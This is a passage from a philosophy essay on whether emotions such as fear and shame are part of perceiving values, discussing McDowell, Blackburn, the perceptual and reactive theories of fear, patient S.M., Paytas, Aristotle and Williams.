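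McDowell doubts that this is always possible. An anthropologist might list what some villagers call cruel, including a slap, a nickname, a long silence and a birthday present. Each was cruel because of its non-evaluative features, such as what the present was and who gave it to whom. But it doesn't follow that these acts share anything she could recognise without understanding what the villagers object to. If she doesn't understand that, she won't know whether a new case, such as a joke, belongs on the list.

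She might try to work it out from the villagers' reactions. López de Sa (2008) describes a view on which the pattern behind an evaluative term essentially involves the responses of people like us, even if the things themselves share no pattern. For example, funny remarks might have nothing in common except that we find them funny. On this view, an anthropologist who recorded enough reactions might be able to predict how people would use the word. But a whole room may laugh at a remark that isn't funny, and she couldn't tell from a record of the reactions which were right.

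### How values resemble colours

McDowell (1985), in *Values and Secondary Qualities*, compares values with colours in response to J. L. Mackie, who thought that values seem to be part of the world but aren't. Mackie found it incredible that anything could have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it. McDowell thinks this looks incredible partly because Mackie expects a real value to be like a shape, which people can understand without considering its effect on anyone. Colours are different. Being red is a matter of looking red to people like us in suitable conditions, so nobody can explain redness without mentioning experience. Yet a tomato in a dark cupboard is still red. Ross and Turner (2005), in *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency*, explain that such a property depends on minds in the sense that a psychological response is part of what it is, but is independent of them in the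 sense that it exists even when nobody is having the response.

McDowell holds a form of sensibility theory, on which values are real but people can understand them only by reference to the responses they merit. This distinguishes values from colours, which merely cause experiences. Something dangerous merits fear, but a harmless moth doesn't, however many people it frightens. Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?*, sums up McDowell's proposal as the claim that moral qualities are "dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents".

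This difference allows a whole community to be wrong about values. In *Response to Dan López de Sa*, McDowell (2006) describes our conception of what values there are as "a work in progress". The difference also limits how much the comparison with colours can prove. Colours show that a property can be real even though explaining it requires mentioning our responses, but not that anything really merits a response, because we don't see things as red for reasons.

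### Circularity and the question of who "we" are

Critics complain that this account of value is circular. If cruelty is what merits a certain kind of horror, and the only way to say which kind is "horror at cruelty", the account uses the concept it is meant to explain. McDowell (1987), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, accepts that neither the value nor the response comes first in the explanation, and compares them to siblings rather than parent and child. For instance, we can't explain the funny as whatever makes people want to laugh, because people also laugh from embarrassment. To say which laughter counts, we have to mention finding something funny.

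This kind of circularity doesn't matter when the aim is to show how two ideas are connected, but it would defeat an attempt to define "funny" for someone who has never been amused. *McDowell, Williams, and Intuitionism* distinguishes two views on which neither the value nor the response is more basic. On the first, a value is a disposition to elicit a response, and the person responds to the thing as having that disposition. On the second, the thing merits the response, and the person responds as they rationally ought to. McDowell needs the second view, so his account can't reassure anyone who doubts that there are facts about how people ought to respond.

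López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, argues that McDowell can't both defend realism about values and answer Mackie. His dilemma depends on what "we" means when McDowell says values merit responses from us. Suppose human beings had turned out not to care about strangers. If "we" means people as they actually are, helping strangers would still have been good, but those uncaring people wouldn't have wanted to do it. The link between value and motivation, which puzzled Mackie, would then seem accidental. If "we" instead means people however they turn out, the link is secure, but what is good changes with them. López de Sa thinks this leads to relativism.

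McDowell chooses to read "we" as people as they actually are, including their ability to recognise values. He says Mackie's target was the idea that values move anyone who recognises them, apart from weakness of will and the like. No sensible realist thinks values move people who can't see them. It is also an accident that our eyes are sensitive to differences in the wavelength of light, but this doesn't make colours unreal. McDowell adds that two people can disagree about a value without either being to blame, and one of them can still be right.

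This seems a good answer to the dilemma, provided that being moved isn't the only test of whether someone has recognised a value. If it is the only test, the claim that values move everyone who recognises them is trivially true.

### Blackburn's bully

Simon Blackburn, a non-cognitivist, thinks it is dangerous to fuse description with attitude. As Ross and Turner set out his argument, a person takes in a description of a situation and produces an attitude towards it. Keeping the two apart lets people ask whether the situation deserves the attitude. Blackburn's example is a school bully who teases Jimmy, a shy newcomer. On McDowell's view, someone who judges that the teasing is wrong is in a single state that both describes the teasing and aims at ending it. But then the bully may be in a similar state and "just see" that the teasing is fine, and he can tell his critics that they are blind.

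Ross and Turner broadly share Blackburn's non-cognitivism, but they don't think this argument works. Most bullies already think it is wrong to tease shy people, and only need a good talking-to. A bully who doesn't think so needs to learn new concerns. Blackburn would have to say the same, since on his account people's general goals determine which attitudes they form. McDowell can add that training lets people perceive things they used to miss, as when someone learns to hear jazz as more than noise. So the bully can't assume that his critics are the blind ones. McDowell thinks his view should make people humble, since selfish fantasy distorts how they see things.

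The view is also compatible with neutral descriptions, so a teacher can still tell the bully that Jimmy is shaking. McDowell grants, for the sake of argument, that awareness of a friend's trouble may be neutral in itself.

### Is silencing believable?

*Virtuous Construal* (Vigani 2019) defends silencing against philosophers who find it unrealistic. Blackburn says that someone who isn't even tempted by the alternative would have a "god-like nature". Jeffrey Seidman imagines a shopkeeper who can avoid bankruptcy only by being dishonest. McDowell holds that nothing a person has to give up for the sake of virtue counts as a "genuine loss". But if losing the shop is no loss, it is unclear why the shopkeeper has worked so hard to save it.

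Vigani answers that silencing covers much less than its critics suppose. McDowell applies it only where virtue clearly requires something, and it affects only what counts as a reason in deciding what to do. The shopkeeper can grieve for his business and be frustrated by the recession that ruined it without treating the loss as a reason to cheat.

This makes silencing more plausible, but it doesn't show that good people never weigh reasons. Vigani reports another argument McDowell gives for that conclusion. If a man weighed his reasons for and against keeping someone's money, the losing reasons would have used up their force in the weighing, so it would be mysterious how they could still tempt him. I don't find this mysterious, because a man who has decided that a second slice of cake isn't worth it can still be tempted by the smell.

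Vigani also points out that McDowell never says clearly what the salient fact is. It can't be a plain feature of the situation, because the same feature may be a reason for good or bad conduct. That an accusation is true is usually a reason to admit it, but a politician whom a reporter has caught doing something illicit may treat it as a reason to lie. Vigani suggests, without claiming that McDowell had this in mind, that the salient fact is a construal, a person's interpretation of the situation as a whole. If a man unknowingly drops a hundred-dollar bill, a virtuous woman behind him sees an occasion to help, and a vicious one sees a chance to get richer. A continent person feels the attraction of both construals. On this reading, silencing is quite ordinary, because someone who sees only an occasion to help has no reason to keep the money.

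But the vicious woman may experience silencing too. If she sees only a chance to get richer, she sees no reason to give the money back and feels no conflict about keeping it. So seeing a situation clearly and without conflict is no evidence of seeing it correctly.

### How much of this is about feeling?

McDowell thinks perceiving salience is inseparable from being motivated, but this doesn't mean the perception has to include a feeling. In *Virtue and Reason* he writes mostly about concerns and conceptions of how to live. A concern needn't feel like anything at the time. For example, a mother's concern for her children can explain why she checks the car seats while thinking about lunch.

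Feelings do have a background role in McDowell's account. Cavell's list of what people share includes feeling, and McDowell doesn't dispute the subtle non-cognitivist's point that people perceive salience only because of their emotional and appetitive make-up. This supports the claim that people need emotions to acquire moral perception, and perhaps that they must keep certain emotional dispositions afterwards. In a later essay on Aristotle, which Nagase quotes, McDowell says that practical wisdom is "the properly moulded state of the motivational propensities". Vigani likewise takes him to hold that upbringing shapes intellect and desire together. But a propensity is a disposition, so this view supports only the dispositional version of the constitutive claim.

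McDowell's comparison of values with colours involves emotions more directly, since some of the responses that values merit are emotions, such as fear. But danger can merit fear even when people detect it without feeling afraid. A skater may work out from the cracks that the ice is dangerous before she feels anything. Someone who holds the reactive theory, on which emotions respond to values that a person has already apprehended, can therefore accept what McDowell says about merit. The calm paramedic also fits his view, since what she sees moves her to help.

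McDowell also qualifies his claim that people understand a virtuous person's outlook "essentially from within". In note 33 he allows that someone may appreciate what it is like to be inside a way of thinking without being inside it, if it has enough affinity with their own. For example, a woman who left a strict religious community years ago may know exactly which remark will shame her grandmother and understand why it stands out, although it no longer seems shameful to her or moves her.

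That doesn't mean she could understand her grandmother from a completely detached standpoint. She still finds other things shameful, and this may be how she understands what the remark means to her grandmother. McDowell doesn't say how much affinity is enough, or whether it has to include similar feelings. If similar concerns were enough, someone who had never felt shame could grasp an outlook like the grandmother's.

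## Does fear show us danger, or respond to danger already seen?

Philosophers who disagree about emotion in general often argue about fear, because they mostly agree that its formal object, the property it concerns, is danger or something close to it. If a postman can become aware that a dog is dangerous by being afraid of it, then a feeling can be part of perceiving at least one evaluative property, and anger or guilt might be part of perceiving moral ones. But if he has to be aware of the danger before he can be afraid, then fear comes too late to be part of perceiving it.

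For Aristotle, fear is a pain at the appearance of a coming harm, and the harm has to seem near (*Rhetoric* II.5). Everyone knows they will die, but this doesn't bother them while death is a long way off. Fear also requires some hope of escape, he argues, because it makes people deliberate, and nobody deliberates about a hopeless situation. He says that men being beaten to death no longer fear what is coming.

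Aristotle thought that people could know something terrible was about to happen to them without fearing it. This leaves open whether anyone ever needs fear to recognize such a danger.

### Fear as a perception of danger

Christine Tappolet, Sabine Döring and Jesse Prinz all hold some version of the perceptual theory of emotion, on which emotions are, or closely resemble, perceptions of evaluative properties. In Döring's example, the harsh punishment of a toddler seems unjust to someone who is indignant at it, much as a cat seems to be on the mat to someone looking at it. The indignant person doesn't have to infer that the punishment is unjust.

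Massin (2021), in *The reactive theory of emotions*, rejects the perceptual theory but states it carefully. Nobody can hear a tiger growling unless it is growling, yet people can fear a harmless tiger. Perceptual theorists therefore compare emotions with perceptual experiences, which can be illusions. On their view, a frightened postman experiences the dog *as* dangerous, rather than perceiving the danger separately from the dog. He can do this without having the concept of danger, so a baby could do it too. But he must also have access to the dog in some other way, such as by seeing or hearing it, whereas ordinary seeing doesn't depend on another perception like this.

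Prinz tries to explain how a bodily feeling could be about a dog. He thinks fear is the perception of bodily changes such as a racing heart. Dangers reliably cause these changes, and Prinz argues that perceiving the changes has the function of detecting danger and so represents it. A smoke alarm's beeping similarly indicates a fire without resembling one. Taylor discusses Peter Goldie's alternative suggestion that a racing heart is about the dog only in a borrowed sense, because it accompanies a separate mental feeling towards the dog. Taylor replies that this isn't what fear is like, and that the bodily feeling is itself directed at the dog.

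Perceptual theorists can also disagree about whether fear *is* a perception of danger or only contains one. A hiker who fears a bear usually takes the bear to be dangerous, feels her stomach tighten, wants to get away and can't stop watching it. Someone who thinks that fear is a perception will say that the urge to get away is one of its effects. Someone who thinks that fear contains a perception can count the urge as another part of the fear.

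It is easier to believe that fear contains a perception of danger, and this would be enough for fear to inform people about dangers, but it doesn't establish the constitutive claim. A hiker's fear of a bear might combine an unemotional recognition that the bear is dangerous with an unpleasant churning in the stomach, and then the hiker could have the same recognition without the churning. To defend the constitutive claim, a perceptual theorist has to say that the unpleasant feeling is how the bear appears dangerous to the hiker. Many do say this, but it needs a separate argument.

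### Fear as a reaction to danger

Kevin Mulligan, Jean Moritz Müller and Massin defend the reactive theory, on which people fear what already seems dangerous to them. In *Reasons for Fear*, Díaz and Tappolet identify two claims in this theory. One is that the postman can't fear the dog unless he first represents it, non-emotionally, as dangerous. The other is that the dog's apparent danger must be his motivating reason, the consideration in light of which he is afraid. If he is afraid only because he forgot to take his anxiety medication, forgetting it caused his fear but wasn't his motivating reason.

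The theory has some intuitive support. Massin says that on a gloomy day someone may grasp the beauty of a piece of music, or see that a situation is funny, and remain unmoved. He quotes the early twentieth-century philosopher Adolf Reinach, who thought that two men could feel the meanness of an action equally clearly and still react very differently. If Reinach is right, it isn't puzzling that the paramedic sees what matters at a crash and stays calm.

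Reactive theorists disagree about what comes before the emotion. Mulligan thinks it is a feeling of value that isn't itself an emotion. Müller thinks it is a construal, a way of taking the situation in light of one's concerns. Massin allows many states, including beliefs, memories and imaginings. Díaz and Tappolet complain that Mulligan's feelings of value are either emotions under another name or something mysterious. They also point out that Robert Roberts takes construals based on concerns to be emotions.

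On Mulligan's version, someone could hold both that emotions only react to values and that affect helps constitute the perception of them. If the feeling of danger that precedes fear is unpleasant, it counts as affect even though it isn't fear, and it could be part of perceiving the danger. The constitutive claim fails altogether only if that earlier state is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

Díaz and Tappolet reconstruct the reactive theorists' case against learning about danger through fear as follows:

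1. Fear is a response.
2. Responses have motivating reasons.
3. So fear has motivating reasons.
4. The motivating reasons for fear are always evaluative, because they always concern danger.
5. Something can be a person's motivating reason only if that person is aware of it.
6. So nobody can be afraid without being aware of danger.
7. Nobody can be made aware of something they are already aware of.
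8. So fear doesn't make people aware of danger.

"Awareness" here includes merely seeming to be aware, since people can be afraid when there is no danger.

The idea that people can't be made aware of what they already know about is questionable. A skater who has read the warning sign knows that the ice is dangerous, but when it creaks under her, she may become aware of the danger in a way she wasn't before. So even if every fear requires some earlier awareness of danger, fear could still add another kind of awareness. Díaz and Tappolet mostly don't pursue this point, and instead argue against the premise that people always fear things for reasons that concern danger.

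### What people say about their fears

Müller and Mulligan both appeal to how people explain their emotions. According to Müller, people commonly say, for example, that Peter is afraid of losing his job because losing it would threaten him. Díaz and Tappolet checked how common such explanations are in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a collection of more than a billion words of speech and writing from 1990 to 2019.

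The researchers found 175 uses of "afraid because", and in only three did "danger", "threat", "risk", "harm" or a related word appear among the next nine words. They then searched for "afraid of" followed closely by "because". Of the 630 results, twelve mentioned danger or something similar. The researchers considered five of those twelve arguably irrelevant, including one saying it was irrational to fear tarantulas because they aren't dangerous. Other people explained their fear without any of these words, such as a speaker who was afraid of a man "because he was roaring at me".

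A reactive theorist can reply that these explanations take danger for granted. Massin and Müller point out that it would be strange to say, "I'm afraid of the dog because it has big sharp teeth, but they don't make it at all dangerous". They think the first half implies that the teeth make the dog dangerous, which the second half denies. Díaz and Tappolet suggest instead that the sentence sounds strange because it is hard to understand someone who fears a thing while judging that it is *not* dangerous, though it may be easy to understand someone who fears it without having judged the matter.

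To test whether people take danger for granted, Díaz and Tappolet ran an online survey with 51 participants. Each saw two of three statements. One was that an animal's big sharp teeth and rapid approach give reasons to be afraid of it. The others concerned unhygienic street food that can cause food poisoning and a high, slippery cliff edge. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7 and briefly explained their answers. They agreed in 87 of 102 cases, but only 25 of those 87 explanations contained a word such as "danger" or "risk". Such words appeared in 12 of 28 explanations about the cliff, 8 of 31 about the animal and 5 of 28 about the food. People more often wrote about attacks, falls and getting sick.

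The corpus results are evidence against the claim that people commonly explain fear by mentioning danger. They are much weaker evidence about what a frightened person is aware of, because people leave out what they expect others to fill in. A man who says he took an umbrella because it was raining doesn't add that he wanted to stay dry. Díaz and Tappolet reply that danger can't have been too obvious to mention, because some participants did mention it. But people vary in how much they spell out, and a few people explaining why they took an umbrella would probably mention staying dry.

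It is also unclear how different "it might attack me" is from "it is dangerous". Díaz and Tappolet treat words like "attack" as non-evaluative, and say that if every such word were secretly evaluative, no linguistic evidence could count against the reactive theory. They are right, but perhaps linguistic evidence is poorly suited to settling this question. If being dangerous is little more than being likely to hurt someone, then a postman who believes that the dog is about to bite him is close to believing that it is dangerous. The results therefore don't refute the reactive theory, but they remove one of its main arguments, that ordinary speech obviously supports the claim that fear must be a response to danger.

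### Can a response also be an evaluation?

Mitchell (2019), in *Pre-Emotional Awareness and the Content-Priority View*, questions an assumption reactive theorists often make, that if fear is a response, something else must do the evaluating. He suggests that fear is itself an "affective-evaluation" rather than a response to an evaluation. On this view, the postman responds to the dog's teeth and speed, and he first becomes aware that the dog is dangerous through that response. Mitchell compares this to hearing Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and being overcome with joy. The listener has to hear the music first, but it may seem joyous to her only through her joy.

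Mitchell also argues against the reactive theorists' claim that awareness of danger comes before fear. They say that fear feels like a response to danger. To explain this, the earlier awareness can't be unconscious, because people can't experience themselves as responding to something that isn't present to them. Mitchell thinks it can't be a vague background awareness either, because it would be odd to experience fear as a response to an absent-minded sense of how dangerous a cliff edge was. So, in typical cases, the person would have to notice the danger consciously. But when people recall a sudden fright, it isn't obvious that they remember calmly noticing the danger before becoming afraid.

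Mulligan thinks there are clear examples of noticing a value calmly. A joke can strike someone as funny without amusing them, and they may laugh mechanically or not at all. Mitchell answers that such a person is probably mildly amused. He imagines a man who says that the *Mona Lisa* struck him as very beautiful but didn't move him, and says that the man's friend would find this confusing. But many people would probably understand the man, especially if he was tired when he saw the painting. Müller (2021) replies that Mitchell has misunderstood the main reason for accepting the reactive theory, and that a reactive theorist could reject the assumptions behind Mitchell's criticisms of the various candidates for the earlier state.

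Mitchell's suggestion best suits the constitutive claim because, on his view, the feeling does the evaluating. He shows that being a response doesn't prevent fear from doing this. But he doesn't show that fear always does it, or that nothing else could, since a skater can still learn from the cracks that the ice is thin.

### Reasons for fear and reasons for seeing

When people ask someone why they are afraid of something, they expect a justification, but they don't usually ask anyone to justify seeing a tree. Massin takes this to show that emotions are more like beliefs than perceptions, because there are good and bad reasons for beliefs and emotions but none for seeing, smelling or feeling pain.

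Michael Brady develops this into an objection to the perceptual theory. Suppose a woman hears a creak downstairs at night and is afraid. Her fear makes her listen harder and look for reasons to think that there is or isn't a burglar. If she then sees a man climbing through the window, she won't look for further reasons to believe her eyes. Brady concludes, in a version of the direction claim, that emotions get people to look for evidence about values, and that the evidence they find replaces the emotion as a reason for belief.

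Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni also think a fear must be justified by whatever it is based on, such as the sight of the dog. But they think fear is an attitude, like believing or hoping. A belief that it is raining is correct only if it is true, but it is a belief about rain, not about truth. Similarly, they say, fear of a dog is correct only if the dog is dangerous, but the fear doesn't represent the dog as dangerous. They describe the fear as an experience of one's body getting ready to avoid the dog's attack. Massin objects that, on this account, people fear tigers for their sharp teeth and never because they are dangerous. Díaz and Tappolet don't see this as a problem, because they think sharp teeth can be a good reason for fear.

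A perceptual theorist can answer that some perceptions call for reasons. A radiologist may see at a glance that a shadow on a scan is a tumour, and a colleague may sensibly ask her what makes it look like one. Susanna Siegel argues that perceptual experiences can themselves be well or badly founded. In one of her examples, Jill is already afraid that Jack is angry with her, and her fear makes his blank expression look angry. Siegel thinks Jill's experience then gives her less reason than usual to believe that he is angry.

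These cases show that seeing and fearing aren't as different as Massin suggests. The radiologist, for example, can give reasons for what she sees, even though she doesn't infer the tumour from a principle. Nobody asks for a justification for seeing a tree, but the constitutive claim doesn't require seeing and fearing to be alike in every respect. Brady's woman on the stairs is a harder case. If her fear makes her listen but she learns of the danger only when she sees the burglar, the fear plays no part in the awareness itself. Using fear to support the constitutive claim requires examples in which the person already knows the facts and the fear still contributes something to her awareness.

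### Fear that survives disbelief

A man may be too afraid to hold a toy spider even though he knows it is made of rubber. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call such emotions recalcitrant because they persist despite the person's own conflicting judgement. These cases are a problem for the view that fearing something just is judging it to be dangerous. On that view, the man would have to judge both that the toy is dangerous and that it isn't, and he doesn't seem to be confused in that way.

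Perceptual theorists compare recalcitrant fear to an illusion, such as Aristotle's example of the sun looking small. But people with phobias seem irrational in a way that people who experience illusions don't. Nobody would criticise someone because a straight stick looked bent to them in water. If the man's fear is only another misleading appearance, it is hard to say why he should be embarrassed by it.

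Tappolet replies that people can change what they fear much more easily than how things look. Exposure therapy helps many people with spider phobias, but no amount of practice will make the stick in water look straight. So we may hold the man partly responsible for still having the fear. This can't fully explain why he seems irrational, since he would seem so even if he had never heard of any treatment. But his fear also gives him a strong urge to back away from a rubber toy, and he thinks the urge is pointless. The bent-looking stick doesn't make anyone want to do anything. This suggests that fear includes an urge as well as an appearance of danger, and that the urge is what seems irrational.

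Reactive theorists have a problem here as well. On their theory, the toy must seem dangerous to the man before he is afraid of it. He doesn't believe that it is dangerous, so it must seem dangerous to him in some other, non-emotional way. Massin can accept this, because he allows non-conceptual perceptions of value as well as beliefs. But the man's fear may be the only sign that the toy seems dangerous to him, and a perceptual theorist will say that his fear is how it seems dangerous.

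D'Arms and Jacobson don't think that fear must include a thought or construal of danger. They regard it as a natural kind of reaction that motivates people in its own way and can persist even when they judge, on reflection, that they are not in danger. If they are right, such recalcitrant fear is no evidence that fear represents danger, and the comparison with illusions needs other support.

### Patient S.M.

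S.M., an American woman, feels almost no fear of things around her. A rare genetic disease destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. The amygdala helps people detect and react to threats. In 2011, Justin Feinstein and colleagues described what S.M. did when they tried to frighten her.

S.M. had said she hated snakes and spiders, but at an exotic pet shop she held a snake for about three minutes, stroked its scales and touched its tongue. She kept asking to touch bigger and more dangerous snakes, even though an employee told her they might bite. She also reached for a tarantula and had to be held back. She said she was curious. In a haunted house at Halloween, she walked ahead of her group and scared one of the actors by poking him in the head. A man had once held a knife to her throat near a park, and she walked past the same park the next day.

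Although S.M. couldn't feel fear, she could understand that a snake might bite her, and she had just heard someone say so. But she seems to have lacked any sense that this was a reason not to touch it. She was more like a passenger in the subway example who could report the woman's discomfort but doesn't find it relevant than like one who hasn't noticed it. A defender of the constitutive claim would expect this kind of failure in someone without the right emotion.

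Brain damage may have prevented S.M. from registering the snake as dangerous, in which case a reactive theorist would also expect her not to be afraid. Her amygdala damage affects more than the feeling of fear, so her case doesn't show what happens when fear alone is removed. She has trouble recognising frightened faces, partly because she looks at people's eyes less than others do, and she is comfortable standing unusually close to strangers.

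Another experiment strengthens this worry. In 2013, Feinstein and colleagues reported that S.M. and two other patients with similar damage panicked when they breathed air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which makes people feel that they are suffocating. So S.M. can feel fear. Her difficulty seems to lie in the steps by which threats outside the body normally cause fear. Her case doesn't establish that fear is the conscious part of detecting such threats, though one could still argue that it is.

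Not everyone who is unafraid behaves like S.M. An experienced snake handler may hold a cobra without fear and still keep its head well away from her. Unlike S.M., she acts on what she knows. Perhaps she was terrified when she started and fear taught her what to watch for, which would support the acquisition claim. But if she handles the cobra well without feeling anything unpleasant, fear isn't part of how she now perceives the danger.

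### Would a brave person be afraid?

Paytas (2021), in *Be Not Afraid*, argues that it is better not to be afraid at all, whereas most people think that brave people feel fear and overcome it. He also says that we can perceive danger accurately without fear, so the fact that fear is sometimes accurate doesn't justify keeping it.

On Paytas's unusual definition, a person is afraid only if she is motivated to avoid the danger and that motivation wouldn't go away at once if she judged that she ought to face it. He imagines two boxers waiting in their locker rooms with racing hearts and sweaty palms. The challenger can't wait to start, while the champion is thinking about faking an injury. Only the champion is afraid in Paytas's sense. His ideal is someone like a soldier on a solo mission who knows she could turn back and claim she was ambushed, but has no urge to. Unlike a reckless person, she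 understands the risks and cares about her safety.

Paytas says that a person who wants to run but forces herself to stay has fortitude, while someone who is afraid at first and then reasons her way out of the fear has courage. He admires both but ranks fearlessness higher, partly because a fearless person's desires agree with her judgement, and partly because she is more reliable, since someone who has to struggle with an urge to run might one day give in to it. He admits that complete fearlessness is nearly impossible for most people, and he recommends meditation, cold showers and getting used to danger to move towards it.

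Paytas's soldier resembles McDowell's truly brave soldier, for whom danger is no longer a reason to run. But her case doesn't show that people can perceive danger without affect. Paytas says that she has the usual bodily alarm when she crosses enemy lines. On Prinz's theory, she becomes aware of the danger by perceiving that alarm, and Prinz would call this fear. Paytas rules this out only by using the word "fear" for something else. He also builds the perception of danger into his definition, since he says that the bodily arousal responds to a danger the person perceives. He allows that danger may simply strike someone, without any belief, but doesn't say whether perceiving it this way has to involve feeling. The soldier's case would count against the constitutive claim if her alarm is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, because then it isn't affect, but not if it is unpleasant.

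Defenders of fear often say that it is a fitting response to real danger. Paytas replies that an emotion can be fitting even if a good person wouldn't feel it. A woman's envy of a colleague's promotion may be fitting, because the promotion is something good that she wanted and didn't get, but a better person would be happy for her colleague. This seems right, so McDowell's claim that danger merits fear doesn't settle whether brave people feel it.

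Aristotle does not go as far as Paytas. In III.7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he writes that someone who feared nothing, "neither earthquakes nor the waves", would be mad or insensitive to pain. Yet in III.8 he thinks it braver to be fearless in a sudden alarm than in a foreseen danger, because there is no time to prepare and the response has to come from character. In II.5 of the *Rhetoric*, he observes that people are confident at sea either because they have never been in a storm or because they know how to deal with one. Both groups are unafraid, though only the experienced sailors know how dangerous a storm can be.

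A brave person can probably perceive danger sometimes through fear and sometimes without it. A soldier who feels sudden dread in a quiet street may realise that it is too quiet before she can say what has changed. Another may notice the closed shutters and calmly recognise the same danger. Both seem to have perceived it.

### From danger to cruelty

Some of this carries over to moral properties. As with fear, one can ask whether indignation presents an act as unjust or responds to an injustice the person has already recognised. Mitchell's suggestion also applies, since someone might respond to a mocking tone and become aware of the cruelty through that response. People who recognise danger or injustice while staying calm are a problem for the constitutive claim.

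However, people can usually find out whether something is dangerous without consulting anyone's fear. They can count how many skaters have fallen through the ice or wait to see whether the dog bites. That is why S.M. could learn from a shop employee that a snake was dangerous, and why a calm engineer can judge a bridge's safety better than a terrified passenger. Deciding how much harm counts as danger may involve values, but judging danger mostly involves predicting harm.

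We can't find out whether a joke was cruel by waiting to see what happens, because a new employee may laugh along with a cruel joke or be upset by a remark that wasn't cruel. If, as McDowell thinks, there is no list of non-evaluative features that all cruel acts share, someone without the relevant feelings has no obvious other way to recognise cruelty. So the constitutive claim could be false of danger and true of cruelty. But the moral version is also harder to test. We can check how often people's fear matches real danger, but checking how often their indignation matches real injustice depends on someone's moral judgement.

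Most moral perception also concerns other people's interests, whereas the fear that Paytas criticises is fear for oneself. He treats fear for someone else, such as Adrian's fear for her husband in the *Rocky* films, as a separate state because it doesn't come with any particular urge. Someone who feels it might rush in to help, tell the other person to run, or encourage him to stand his ground. Tappolet is inclined to think that both are forms of one emotion but leaves the question open. If they are separate, even proving that people perceive threats to themselves through fear wouldn't show that they perceive threats to others that way. For example, a father who sees a stranger's child step into the road is in no danger himself, and whatever he feels, the danger that matters morally is the child's.

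## What does shame let people see about their own conduct?

People are often ashamed of something they have done, so shame is closer than fear to the moral cases. Aristotle defines shame in *Rhetoric* II.6 as a pain or disturbance at bad things, past, present or future, "which seem likely to involve us in discredit". A man who reads his daughter's diary has done something bad, and other people will think less of him if they find out. But wrongdoing doesn't always lead to a loss of respect, and people can lose respect when they have done nothing wrong. If shame makes people aware of something, is it the wrong or the loss of respect?

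Aristotle's chapter doesn't settle this. He calls shame "a mental picture of disgrace" (the Greek word is *phantasia* again), and disgrace is a matter of reputation. He also says people are ashamed of lacking what nearly everyone like them has, such as an education, and more so if the lack seems to be their own fault. So he thinks people can also be ashamed of a lack that isn't their fault.

### The learner's emotion

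In Book 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle denies that shame is strictly a virtue. It makes people blush, as fear of death makes them turn pale, so it is more like a feeling than a state of character. It suits the young because they live by feeling and make many mistakes, and shame restrains them. Nobody praises an older person for being prone to shame, since he shouldn't be doing anything to be ashamed of.

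Aristotle views shame more favourably in *Nicomachean Ethics* X.9. He says that arguments can't improve most people, because they obey fear rather than shame and avoid bad acts only to escape punishment. For example, explaining why it is base to read someone else's diary won't improve a person who refrains only for fear of a row. Arguments can help young people who already love what is noble (*kalon*) and hate what is base (*aischron*, which also means "shameful").

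In *Aristotle on learning to be good*, Burnyeat (1980) reads Aristotle as saying that parents can tell a child that sharing is just, but she has to do just things, and come to enjoy them for what they are, before the judgement is her own. Burnyeat calls shame the semi-virtue of the learner, who sometimes does wrong but now minds because the act was base.

In *Aristotle on shame and learning to be good*, Jimenez (2020) argues that shame lets learners act from the right motive before they are virtuous. She thinks they must sometimes do this, because habit alone couldn't explain how children who first behaved well for sweets came to behave well because it was noble. Learners who feel shame want decent people to respect them for being good, which already involves caring about being good.

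Suppose a girl makes her cousins laugh by imitating her grandfather's shaking hands. Then she catches her mother's eye and goes red. She already knew that his hands shook and that he was in the room, but now the imitation strikes her as mean. On an account like Jimenez's, her shame stops her from doing it again and is also part of how she comes to judge such things the way her mother does, eventually without needing to look at her mother.

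A review of Jimenez's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether Aristotle held this view. Aristotle says that people who feel shame love what is noble, but not that shame makes them love it. They might need that love before they can be ashamed in the right way, and in the *Politics* he says that music teaches people to enjoy noble actions. He also describes citizen soldiers who stand firm out of shame, but never says that they are developing real courage. These are good objections to Jimenez's reading of Aristotle, but they don't settle whether children learn as she describes.

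### Williams's imagined observer

Williams (1993), in *Shame and Necessity*, calls it a "silly mistake" to think that shame is just fear of discovery. His example is Achilles, who refuses the Greek commanders' treasure in the *Iliad* and would not have crept out at night to take it even if he were sure of getting away with it. Likewise, the girl may have learned more than to check whether her mother is watching.

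Williams thinks that shame involves an internalised other, an imagined observer whose reactions the ashamed person respects. Hector dreads hearing a lesser man say that he ruined his people, but this troubles him because he thinks it would be true. In the *Odyssey*, the princess Nausicaa worries that people will gossip if they see her with a handsome stranger, and adds that she herself would think badly of a girl who behaved like that.

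Williams argues that an imagined observer adds something even if he always agrees with the person imagining him. The observer is "potentially somebody rather than nobody", because he stands for the way real people would treat that person. Williams doesn't think anyone should want to do without him. Plato asks his readers to imagine a just man whom everybody believes to be unjust. Williams retells this from the man's point of view. The man thinks he is just, but everyone else treats him as though he weren't, so he can't easily tell whether he is the only just person around or a crank.

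Williams also thinks that people can learn things through shame that they can't learn through guilt. A man who deserts a friend out of cowardice may feel guilty about what happened to the friend and ashamed of having been a coward. Williams imagines someone who mails a petty reply to a trivial slight and is ashamed of it. He feels somewhat better, but not completely, when he learns that the letter never arrived. The letter hurt nobody, so his remaining shame is about what sending it shows about him. Williams adds that it can be hard to tell whether such shame comes from the intention, the act or the outcome.

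This last point helps those who think feeling is part of moral perception, because the letter-writer can be ashamed before he knows exactly what he is ashamed of. A reactive theorist can answer, consistently with Williams's example, that the letter-writer had already noticed the pettiness but couldn't yet put it into words.

Williams's account also covers shame that has nothing to do with conduct. An artist's model who has been posing calmly becomes ashamed when she realises that the painter now looks at her with desire. She has done nothing wrong, and the painter may even think he is paying her a compliment. He says that the root of shame is a loss of power, and that the model has lost the protection of her role. Webster and Bero (2022), in *Shame and the Ethical in Williams*, warn against looking for "some special affinity between shame and ethical life". If shame is at root an awareness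 of being exposed, it will make people aware of their moral failings only some of the time.

### Shame in people who did nothing wrong

Some psychologists think people feel shame when they blame a failure on their own lasting defects, whatever anyone else thinks. In *The true trigger of shame*, Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues (2018) defend the rival view that shame evolved to limit the damage when others think badly of a person, whether or not the person deserves it.

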